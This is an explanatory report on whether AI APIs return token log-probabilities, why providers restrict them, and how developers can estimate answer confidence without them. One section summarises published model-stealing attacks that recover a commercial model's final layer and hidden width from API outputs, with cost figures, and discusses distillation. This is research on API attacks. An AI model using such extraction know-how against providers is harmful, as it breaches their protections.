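In 2025, neither Anthropic's API nor Mistral's had a setting for log-probabilities, although Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. xAI's API reference listed such a setting.

In early 2025, DeepSeek's API returned log-probabilities for the chat model but gave an error when they were requested for the reasoning model, R1. The API did return R1's full reasoning trace, and DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could compute the missing log-probabilities.

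Open-weight models are the dependable option because no provider can withdraw log-probabilities from someone who runs the model. Developers who don't run one themselves can use commercial hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which in 2025 documented settings that return a few alternatives per token. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma respectively.

### What a returned list leaves out

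According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the token a model outputs isn't always the most likely one, so code that reads the first item in the list of alternatives may report the probability of a token the model didn't output.

The list also omits most of the vocabulary. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and the API returns five, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03. These add up to 0.90, so the other 199,995 tokens share the remaining 0.10, and none can have more than 0.03. This is enough to put bounds on the entropy, which several confidence scores use, but not to calculate it exactly.

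| Assumption about the missing 0.10 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Concentrated on as few tokens as possible | 1.39 |
| Spread evenly over all the other tokens | 2.48 |
| Ignored, with the five probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 | 1.04 |

The common shortcut of rescaling gives an entropy here that is below the lowest possible true value. It also raises the top token's probability from 0.60 to 0.67, which makes the model look more confident than it was. Returning twenty alternatives leaves out much less probability than returning five. The problem is worst at uncertain positions, which a confidence score is meant to identify, and almost disappears when a single token has nearly all the probability.

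Multiple-choice questions with lettered answers are easier, because a developer needs only the letters' probabilities. If a letter is missing from the list the API returns, its probability is at most that of the least likely token on the list. OpenAI warns that the API may return fewer alternatives than requested, so even a request for 20 doesn't guarantee that all four letters will appear.

### Altered and missing values

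An API may not return exactly the values the model computed. A developer in the GPT-5 thread claims that OpenAI calculates a separate set of probabilities for customers, which hides its internal control tokens and masks the probability of any chosen token outside the top 20. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but the masking claim has some support. A thread listed on OpenAI's developer forum is about log-probabilities of exactly −9999, which OpenAI has used as a placeholder for very unlikely tokens.

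A single −9999 placeholder in a 100-token answer lowers the average log-probability by about 100, so the geometric mean of the token probabilities falls to practically zero. Software has to detect the placeholder and handle it separately.

Fixed output formats can also change the reported log-probabilities. To guarantee a format, the software blocks every token that would break it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For example, if a model would answer a question with "unclear" at a probability of 0.6, "yes" at 0.3 and "no" at 0.1, a format that allows only "yes" and "no" raises the probability of "yes" to 0.75. The provider would report the logarithm of 0.75 if it computes log-probabilities after the rescaling, or of 0.3 if it computes them before. A developer can find out which by sending the same question with and without the format.

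Identical requests can also return different log-probabilities. Computers round the result of each addition, so a total depends slightly on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order can change with the other requests the server is handling. OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical results even for requests that fix the random seed, a setting it has now deprecated. A developer using small differences in log-probability should first repeat some requests to see how much the values vary.

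In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, developers reported that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini occasionally returned a normal answer with an empty log-probability field. A reply on OpenAI's behalf first said that the field is optional by design and that software should handle an empty field. After complaints, a later reply promised a fix but gave no date.

Several developers found that log-probabilities were missing more often with long prompts, including one of 50,019 tokens. Another developer, who had asked a model to score large batches of public comments, found them missing in the requests where the model gave inconsistent scores and rated comments that didn't exist. If this pattern is general, a warning system that treats a missing value as "no warning" would fail to flag some of the worst answers. Treating a missing value as a reason to check the answer would be safer.

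Finally, OpenAI's log-probabilities cover only the text of the message the customer receives. They don't cover the hidden reasoning, and developers in the same thread report getting none when a model calls a function in the customer's software. An application that lets a model search a database or issue a refund would therefore get no log-probabilities for the call, which may be the part that most needs checking.

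### What the companies have said

Neither company has fully explained the restriction. OpenAI states a rule about reasoning models in its error message but gives no reason for it. Google confirmed in its reply about the Gemini 3 models that the removal was deliberate but did not say why.

Google came closest to an explanation when discussing its newer Interactions API, which launched in December 2025 without log-probabilities. LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, asked why they were missing. The reply, which again appears to come from Google staff, was that Google had simplified the API by removing "candidates" (alternative complete responses to one prompt in its older API) so that developers get the single best answer directly. Removing candidates doesn't require removing log-probabilities, because a single response has them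 too, but the reply shows that Google saw the omission as part of simplifying the product.

Both companies have removed other technical controls at about the same time. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Google deprecated its temperature setting when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026. The companies may have restricted log-probabilities partly because they are moving away from low-level settings in general.

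### Protection against copying

Outsiders can use probabilities to learn facts about a model that its developer keeps secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in API fees. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal state, which OpenAI had not published, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated the same width at about 4,096 numbers, for less than $1,000.

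The final layer isn't enough to run a model without the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing it, and both OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to make it harder.

This threat alone probably doesn't explain the later removals. Google announced log-probabilities on Vertex AI in July 2025, more than a year after both papers appeared, and OpenAI brought them back for GPT-5.1 that November. Both companies evidently thought at the time that they could return some log-probabilities without revealing too much.

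A broader concern is that a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a process called distillation, and that probabilities make each answer more informative. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 0.70. An imitator who sees only text would need about 84 samples from the same context to estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.05, whereas a single log-probability gives it directly. Log-probabilities for twenty alternatives per token reveal much of the model's distribution at each position.

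Withholding log-probabilities makes imitating a model less efficient but doesn't prevent it. DeepSeek trained its small distilled models, including the 1.5-billion-parameter model used in several of the experiments on trace confidence, on text generated by R1. Hindering imitation is still a plausible motive for a company whose most expensive asset is the behaviour of its best model.

### Hidden reasoning and the cost of the feature

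Companies that hide reasoning traces have a reason to withhold the log-probabilities of the tokens in them, because a list of the most likely tokens at each position would reveal most of the text. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the traces.

This argument is weaker for the final answer, whose text the customer sees anyway. The answer's probabilities depend on the hidden trace, so they might reveal a little about it, though much less than the trace itself would. If a model answers "12" but assigned "15" a probability of 0.2, the trace probably left some doubt between the two.

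Secrecy about reasoning traces only partly explains OpenAI's rule. The rule allows log-probabilities when there is no trace to hide, but it also forbids a custom temperature whenever reasoning is on, and a temperature setting reveals nothing directly about a trace. Secrecy also doesn't explain the refusal for gpt-5-chat, which had no trace. DeepSeek's policy is even harder to explain this way, since the company refused to return log-probabilities for a model whose traces and weights were both public. Some of these refusals may come from a technical decision about how to run reasoning models.

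Returning log-probabilities does add work for the provider. The model computes them anyway, but the provider has to select, store and send the top alternatives at every position. A 1,000-token answer with 20 alternatives per token has 20,000 entries. At about 50 bytes each, they add a megabyte of data to around 5 kilobytes of text. The provider must also keep the feature working with every other option, and the faults on GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 suggest that this takes effort. If few customers use log-probabilities, dropping them is an easy way to avoid this overhead.

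A developer in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* suspected that OpenAI left out log-probabilities to avoid drawing attention to how much a model's output varies between identical requests. The developer offered no evidence about OpenAI's intentions, and OpenAI later added log-probabilities to the Responses API, which counts against the suspicion.

A better reason for restricting access, which neither company has given, is that customers would be misled if they read the probability of an answer after a reasoning trace as a confidence score. That risk would justify a clear warning in the documentation, but it is a poor reason to withhold log-probabilities from researchers, who know what these values measure.

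### The case for access

The main argument for access is that it lets outsiders check a model's calibration. Plaut and colleagues could measure how well GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo ranked their right answers above wrong ones only because OpenAI returned log-probabilities for both. OpenAI has since scheduled both models for shutdown, after which nobody outside the company will be able to repeat those measurements. Outsiders also can't run the same test on GPT-6 Astra, so customers have to rely on what OpenAI publishes to judge how far to trust its token probabilities.

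Log-probabilities also make small changes to a model easier to detect. If an update lowers the probability of one answer from 0.70 to 0.65, a developer who sees only text would need about 1,400 samples before the update and 1,400 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With log-probabilities, the developer could see the value move from −0.36 to −0.43 in a few requests, as long as identical requests normally vary by much less than that. Finlayson and colleagues list detecting model updates as one use of API outputs.

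Models change under a fixed name. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind its "chat-latest" label. In September 2026, it fixed a bug that had weakened image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Google now sends requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The companies announced all of these changes. Customers who miss an announcement, or whose provider makes none, need another way to detect a change, especially if they fitted a calibration correction to the old version.

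Access to log-probabilities would help less with reasoning models than with direct answers, such as classification labels. Returning them for a reasoning model's final answer would let users test for model changes again and let researchers confirm the overconfidence, but it wouldn't give most users a useful warning.

### Partial access

As a compromise, a provider could return only the log-probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came close to this in early 2026, when requests for several alternatives failed but the chosen token's value was still available. That value is enough to calculate a corrected average over an answer, but not to compare four option letters or calculate entropy. Someone trying to imitate the model would learn much less from it than from 20 alternatives.

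Simple rounding is less attractive because it can erase the small differences between probabilities near 1. The log-probabilities of 0.9994 and 0.99996 are −0.0006 and −0.00004, and rounding to two decimals turns both into 0. Rounding the log-odds to one decimal instead would give 7.4 and 10.1, which keeps the two answers distinct. A provider that wants to return coarse values without destroying the ranking should therefore round the log-odds.

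A daily quota on log-probabilities would leave room for testing while slowing imitation. With 10,000 a day, a researcher could test a model on 10,000 multiple-choice questions, while an imitator who wanted a billion would need about 270 years with one account. However, imitators can open many accounts, and quotas offer less protection against extracting a model's final layer, which takes far less data. A more direct defence against extraction is to limit which settings customers can combine. Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers refuse requests that both ask for log-probabilities and adjust the model's preference for particular tokens.

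Some customers need only the probabilities of their own labels. In October 2026, OpenAI released the Decisions API, which turns text and images into typed answers. The changelog doesn't mention probabilities, but such a service could return one for each allowed answer. A company that sorts messages into "safe" and "unsafe" would then get a confidence score without OpenAI disclosing anything about the rest of the vocabulary.

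Vetted access could serve researchers who need more. OpenAI already restricts GPT-6 Rosalind, its life sciences model, to organisations it has approved. It could use the same process to give approved researchers full log-probabilities, perhaps including those of hidden traces, under an agreement not to train models on them. The weakness is that the provider would choose who may examine its models. An independent body could choose instead, though the provider would still have to agree to take part.

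## Estimating confidence without log-probabilities

A developer who receives only text can still estimate how likely an answer is to be right. They can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, ask the model how confident it is, or pass the answer to a separate model trained to predict errors. A company that trains its own model can also reward it for stating its confidence accurately.

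### Agreement among repeated answers

To measure agreement, the software sends the same question several times in separate conversations, groups the answers by meaning, and reports the share in the largest group. If the answers are numbers or labels, it can group them just by comparing the text. Welch and colleagues found that for models that reason before answering, agreement usually ranks answers better than the answer-token probability does.

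Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer. A share estimated from them has a typical error of about 0.14, which is too large to reliably distinguish a true share of 0.7 from one of 0.8. Halving the error takes forty samples.

The share of samples that give the most common answer also tends to be too high when there are few samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average, because chance usually makes the split uneven. The bias is greatest when the model is most uncertain, which is when a warning matters most.

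Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. Customers of GPT-6 Astra can't set it, so they measure agreement at a temperature that OpenAI chooses and could change.

### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

If 80% of a model's traces misread a question in the same way, the most common answer's share of the samples will settle near 0.80 as the developer draws more of them, even though that answer is wrong.

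In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested agreement among sampled answers on 700 hard questions from seven benchmarks. With ten samples per question from Llama 3.1 (8B), agreement had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A related score, semantic entropy, stayed between 0.476 and 0.486 as the number of samples rose from 10 to 40. The same software reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, whose answers are short. The average log-probability of the response was also a poor signal on the hard questions, with an AUROC of 0.413.

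Hayes and colleagues give two explanations. The model sometimes repeated the same wrong reasoning in every sample, and the software that grouped the answers, which was trained on pairs of short sentences, failed on answers several paragraphs long. Agreement between samples worked much better in Li and colleagues' tests on MATH, where the final answers are short. A developer can avoid much of the grouping problem by requesting a short final answer and comparing only that.

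### Asking the model for its confidence

Stated confidence needs only a short extra request, such as "How confident are you that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100?" *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On three sets of questions, the stated figures were typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often cutting the ECE by half.

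The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues look much worse. The six post-trained models they tested on MMLU in the chat format had an average ECE of 0.61 when stating percentages and 0.50 when choosing from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". Much of the difference arises because they asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. Suppose a model answers 73% of questions correctly and states 90% confidence in any answer it is asked about. Its ECE would be 0.17 if it were asked only about its own answers, but 0.65 if it were asked about all four options, because only 25% of the options are correct.

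| Answers it is asked about | Average stated confidence | Share that are right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one it chose | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| All four options | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The same tendency produces an ECE nearly four times as high in the second test. An ECE of 0.61 shows that the models gave high confidence to answers that can't all be right. Their four confidence figures for one question added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how they expressed confidence. The pretrained versions had an average ECE of 0.39 for percentages, so post-training made the problem worse. Because the choice of test affects ECE this much, 0.61 doesn't mean that users who ask about the model's chosen answer will see errors of that size, or that stated confidence has become worse since 2023.

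In a test closer to what a user would see, Hayes and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B how confident they were in their own answers to questions from 20 benchmarks. About half of the answers were correct. The ECE was 0.299 and the AUROC was 0.610. Platt scaling lowered the ECE to 0.034, but the Brier score was still 0.232, close to the 0.25 that would result from giving every answer a confidence of about 50%. The scaled confidence scores matched accuracy on average but did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

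A single confidence rating can also combine different kinds of doubt. An AI agent may be unsure how to carry out a request or unsure what the user wants, and only the second is a reason to ask the user. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents give two ratings, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request was. In a simulated household where half the requests lacked necessary details, this raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for asking at the right time by 73% over a prompt for a single rating.

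### Answers presented as the model's own

Stated confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers either in the assistant's turn of the conversation, as if the model had written them, or in the user's turn. The models stated higher confidence when an answer appeared as their own. The table shows how much the stated percentage and its ECE fell when the answer was in the user's turn instead.

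| Test | Fall in stated confidence (percentage points) | Fall in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all four options | 18.1 | 0.179 |
| MMLU without options | 16.5 | 0.148 |
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 0.080 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.0 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 11.2 | 0.087 |

All rows except the last are averages over the six open models. The effect varied widely among them. On MMLU, the ECE fell by 0.347 for Qwen3 (30B) but only by 0.020 for Llama 3.1 (70B), which could be chance.

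Models rated answers more highly when they appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's, although models trained to please users might be expected to do the opposite. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That can't fully explain the results on four-option MMLU, where they placed every option in the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have chosen, and the position alone was enough to raise confidence.

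To apply the remedy, a developer only has to open a new conversation, put the question and the answer together in the user's message, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. But lowering every confidence figure reduces the ECE of any overconfident model, even if confidence in wrong answers falls no further than confidence in right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results don't show that the remedy makes errors easier to find. It could also make a model that is rarely wrong underconfident.

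### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary RLVR ignores the stated figure, but a company that trains its own model can make it part of the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

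$$q^2 - (c - q)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states exactly $q$, and the first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right. In the earlier example, where answer A was right 60% of the time and B 40%, the rewards are as follows:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward under RLVR | Expected reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
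| A | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The best policy is still to answer A every time, so the probability of the answer's tokens remains near 1. That policy now also includes writing "0.6" next to the answer.

The penalty also weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the expected reward by 0.10 under RLVR but by only 0.03 with the penalty. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 with the penalty increases it by 0.17. This may be one reason models trained this way are sometimes slightly less accurate.

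*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on factual questions with an algebraically identical reward. The model's ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Its Brier score after training was 0.166, well below the 0.230 that a constant confidence of 35.8% would score, so its stated confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

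*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the two figures move apart. If it is wrong, the reward falls as confidence in the reasoning rises. With these terms added, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both terms had a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would maximise its reward by stating 48% confidence in its answer. Smaller weights cause a smaller bias. A slight push towards underconfidence may help on unfamiliar questions, where models trained with the plain Brier penalty are still overconfident.

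### Stated figures that bunch together

Calibration rewards work less well than the formula suggests, because models' stated confidence takes only a few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers from three open models before any calibration training and found a stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. The values were still bunched together after training with the Brier penalty. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

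Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence values that a model states during training. Wang and colleagues prove that it pushes the model towards a given value in proportion to how often the model already states that value. If a model writes "0.3" 1% of the time, training strengthens that value very slowly, even on questions where 0.3 would be right.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the question's success rate and that response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 responses are right, each right response gets a target of 0.7 and each wrong one 0.2, so the targets still average 0.4, the question's success rate. The training data then include equal numbers of responses for every target value.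 The model learns the confidence figure from all of these responses but the reasoning only from the right ones.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid written figures altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, which can be called "high" and "low", and reads their probabilities at a fixed place after the answer:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

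Because $c$ varies continuously, training can adjust it directly instead of relying on the model to sample a better value. The training target combines whether the answer was correct with the model's success rate on that question. Because the developer trained it for this purpose, the token probability here does estimate the chance that an answer is right.

All three studies tested Qwen3-8B. In the table, RLCR is the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The last column covers questions unlike the training data. Lee and Lee tested on other subjects, as did Wang and colleagues, while Fan and colleagues trained on code and tested on mathematics.

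| Study | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee | RLVR | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Fan and colleagues | RLVR | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| | RLCR | 68.2% | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| | CREDO | 75.3% | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Wang and colleagues | RLVR | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
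| | RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

The studies used different questions, so only rows from the same study are comparable. CREDO's first three figures come from one training run, and the other figures in that study are averages of three runs. Every method had better ECE and AUROC than RLVR, but all were less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

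Bunching also limits how finely a developer can set a threshold for flagging answers. In Fan and colleagues' study, RLCR's confidence figures allowed 15 thresholds on mathematics and 12 on code, compared with 372 and 932 for CREDO. Part of the loss comes from sampling a single figure. When the researchers averaged over the probabilities of the digits an RLVR-trained model might have written, its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864 with no retraining. A developer whose API returns log-probabilities for the stated figure could do something similar.

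Customers can't apply any of these training methods to a commercial model, because they all change the weights. Providers could apply them without releasing log-probabilities, returning the result as ordinary text or, for CREDO's score, as one extra number in the reply.

### Pinocchio, an outside estimator

Developers can also have a separate model judge the answers. Hayes and colleagues trained one such model, Pinocchio, on 32,419 responses that seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, gave to questions from 20 benchmarks. Pinocchio takes the question, the response, any images and, if known, the names of the benchmark and the model, and estimates the probability that the response is correct. The largest version has 8 billion parameters, but a text-only version with 0.8 billion does about as well and needs only one pass per answer.

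Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.862 on new responses from the seven models. Hayes and colleagues also tested it on thirteen models whose responses it had not been trained on, and the average was 0.814. Scores ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 0.804. Including weaker models in the training data raised the average AUROC across eleven of the unseen models from 0.649, when the training responses came from four strong models, to 0.814 with all seven.

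Pinocchio's probabilities transfer less well than its ranking. On four unseen open models, the overall ECE was 0.259, and correcting the scores with 100 labelled answers lowered it to 0.076 with Platt scaling or 0.058 with isotonic regression. A company would therefore need some labelled answers of its own before showing Pinocchio's output as a percentage.

### Question difficulty or the state of the model?

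A high AUROC on a mixture of benchmarks can come largely from recognising hard questions. In the main test, the models answered 88% of the questions from one benchmark correctly and 17% of those from another. The accuracies that Hayes and colleagues report imply that using each benchmark's accuracy as the score for all its answers, regardless of what they say, would give an AUROC of about 0.75 on this test. That is better than every baseline in their main comparison, including stated confidence, but well below Pinocchio's 0.863. On the 700 hard questions that Llama 3.1 answered, this method would give 0.81, the same as Pinocchio.

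Pinocchio also uses the answer. Hayes and colleagues compared responses to the same question, using 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not. Pinocchio's average AUROC was 0.726, even though question difficulty can't help in this comparison. Pinocchio could have achieved part of that by recognising the style of a stronger model, but the model's name doesn't explain the result. When the researchers paired responses with other models' names, the scores still followed the correctness of the response, with an AUROC of 0.705. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed the overall AUROC by less than 0.02.

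Much less of the signal seems to concern the particular model that answered. Removing the model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.863 to 0.850. Also removing the benchmark's name lowered it to 0.813, and a company's own questions have no benchmark name. Pinocchio's score also cannot reflect how close a model came to answering differently. If a model writes "Lyon" in nine samples out of ten, but in only five out of ten after an update, agreement between samples falls, while the same question and reply still get the same score from Pinocchio.

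Pinocchio therefore works more as a grader trained on many similar answers than as a measure of the model's uncertainty. This can help it find errors, because it can reject an answer that the model would repeat every time. But it also needs knowledge of the subject. Within single benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.958 on LiveBench but only 0.653 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. The software also cuts each response off after 800 characters, so it may miss an error near the end of a long answer.

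### A small model as a proxy

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, try to recover the missing probabilities by training a small open model to imitate the commercial one. Their method, DisAAD, collects several answers from the commercial model to each of about 100 prompts and keeps the ones that agree best with each other. The small model learns to produce similar answers, while a second network learns to tell the imitations from the originals. Training continues until the second network can no longer do so reliably. To score a new answer from the commercial model, DisAAD runs it through the small model and combines the logits at the least certain tokens.

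With GPT-4 as the target and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the proxy, the AUROC was 0.81 on TruthfulQA, 0.70 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy, computed from repeated samples of GPT-4, scored 0.50, 0.66 and 0.58. Once the proxy is ready, each new answer needs only one pass through that small model.

However, the imitation contributed little of this. Cui and colleagues also scored the TruthfulQA answers with the small model before it had learned from the target.

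| Target model | AUROC with untrained proxy | AUROC with trained proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.723 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

About nine tenths of the improvement over chance was already there. The score seems mainly to measure whether the answer is plausible under a small model, which may depend much more on the question's difficulty and the answer's content than on GPT-4's own probabilities. This fits Cui and colleagues' argument that small models are useful here because they are less overconfident than large ones. The approach may not extend to long reasoning. When Zollo and colleagues used the pretrained versions of reasoning models to score those models' final answers, the ranking was no better than chance.

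### Comparing the substitutes

| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Text | Five to ten answers or more | 0.16 to 0.29 on mathematics | 0.66 to 0.80 on mathematics, near 0.5 on hard questions with long answers |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short request | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Trained stated confidence or CREDO | Weights, for the training | A few extra tokens | 0.09 to 0.16, or 0.12 to 0.31 on unfamiliar questions | 0.76 to 0.93 |
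| Pinocchio | Text | One pass through a small model | 0.26 on unseen models, 0.06 to 0.08 after correction with 100 labels | 0.81 on unseen models |
| DisAAD | Text, including about 1,000 sampled answers for training | One pass through a small model | 0.07 on TruthfulQA | 0.69 to 0.81 for GPT-4 |

These figures come from different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The agreement figures for mathematics come from Li and colleagues' balanced test sets. Pinocchio's AUROC is the hardest to compare because its test mixed benchmarks of very different difficulty. A company whose questions are all about equally hard should expect a lower AUROC.

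The methods also fail on different answers. Agreement between samples misses mistakes that the model repeats, but an outside estimator may catch them if it knows the subject. A second or third sample would often expose a plausible wrong answer that the model gave by chance and an outside estimator missed. A developer could therefore run an outside estimator on every answer and pay for repeated samples only where an error would be serious.

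Measuring agreement between samples is expensive for agents. An agent that takes 30 steps makes 30 requests, and drawing ten samples at every step would take 300. Pinocchio, like stated confidence, needs only text and a single pass, so Matsnev goes too far in concluding that developers who build agents on commercial APIs can in practice use only confidence that the agent states itself. But Hayes and colleagues found that Pinocchio was close to chance at judging single steps of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.53, so for now it suits an agent's final answer better than its intermediate steps.

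## What tools built on other companies' models can show their users

A tool that receives log-probabilities can colour each word by its probability, show alternatives when the user points at a word, and send answers below a confidence threshold to a person for review. A tool built on a model that doesn't return them needs substitutes, and word-level displays are the hardest to replace. But coloured words have helped people less than their designers hoped, so for many tools losing the review threshold matters more.

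### Interfaces that display probabilities

OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its early text-completion models, could highlight tokens with high or low probabilities. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* notes that OpenAI offers no easy way to see these probabilities for GPT-4o, and uses custom code to request them through the API.

OpenAI's 2023 guide showed developers how to build such features themselves. A news site could file headlines automatically when the chosen category's probability exceeds a threshold and send the rest to an editor. An autocomplete feature could suggest a word only when the model is nearly sure of it. A question-answering tool could ask the model whether a document contains enough information to answer, then read the probability of "True". In one example, that probability was 99.6% for a question the document only partly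 covered. OpenAI warns that the probability measures how certain the model is of its classification, and that the classification may still be wrong.

### Highlights in code completions

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlighting tokens helps programmers correct code. The researchers gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python problems, each with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model and a ten-minute limit. Each programmer worked on one solution without highlights, one with highlights on tokens whose probability was below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. To identify likely edits, the researchers had six other programmers correct each solution beforehand and marked the tokens that at least four of them changed. Both methods highlighted about the same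 amount of code.

| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit over no highlights. Programmers were about 10% faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

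The probability-based highlights often fell on correct code. Codex has many reasonable options when it names a variable or starts a new statement, so the token it writes there may have a low probability. In one solution, the highlights missed the word "end", which isn't a Python keyword. Programmers working without highlights changed 23% of the tokens that the probability threshold would have marked, barely more than the 21% they changed overall. They changed 47% of the tokens that the edit-based method would have marked, but that method had an unusual advantage because its data came from corrections to the same solutions.

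In interviews, the programmers also rejected some features that log-probabilities make possible. Almost all disliked seeing exact percentages, and they found it quicker to retype a token than to choose from a list of alternatives. Many liked shading in several strengths, and some wanted to set the threshold themselves. Several had assumed that code without highlights was correct, but highlights can't mark missing code, and one solution mishandled a special case because the code for it was missing.

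### Highlights in search, reasoning and medical questions

Probability-based highlights worked much better in an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They had 120 people compare cars using a search tool built on GPT-3. For some participants, the tool coloured figures red if their probability was 50% or less. On a question chosen because the tool's first reply was likely to contain a wrong figure, 26% of participants picked the right car without highlights, 53% did with red highlights, and 58% did when more probable figures were also shown in green. Participants who saw highlights searched again more often.

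The design favored the highlights in two ways. The researchers chose a question on which the wrong figure was likely to have a low probability. They also gave GPT-3 the correct figures for every search except the first on that question, so searching again usually produced the right answer, whereas an ordinary tool might repeat its mistake. The experiment still shows that people will act on a warning about a specific number they can easily check. Spatharioti and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 in an earlier experiment but had to go back to GPT-3 because the newer model didn't return token probabilities.

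Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was good or bad at random. One group saw tokens with a probability below 37% in red and those between 37% and 61% in pink. On the logic questions, the highlights made people better at rejecting wrong advice but also seemed to make them follow right advice less often, and the overall balance between the two didn't improve significantly. A fixed sentence reminding people to verify the advice, which doesn't require log-probabilities, did improve the balance on these questions. Neither intervention improved it on the estimates.

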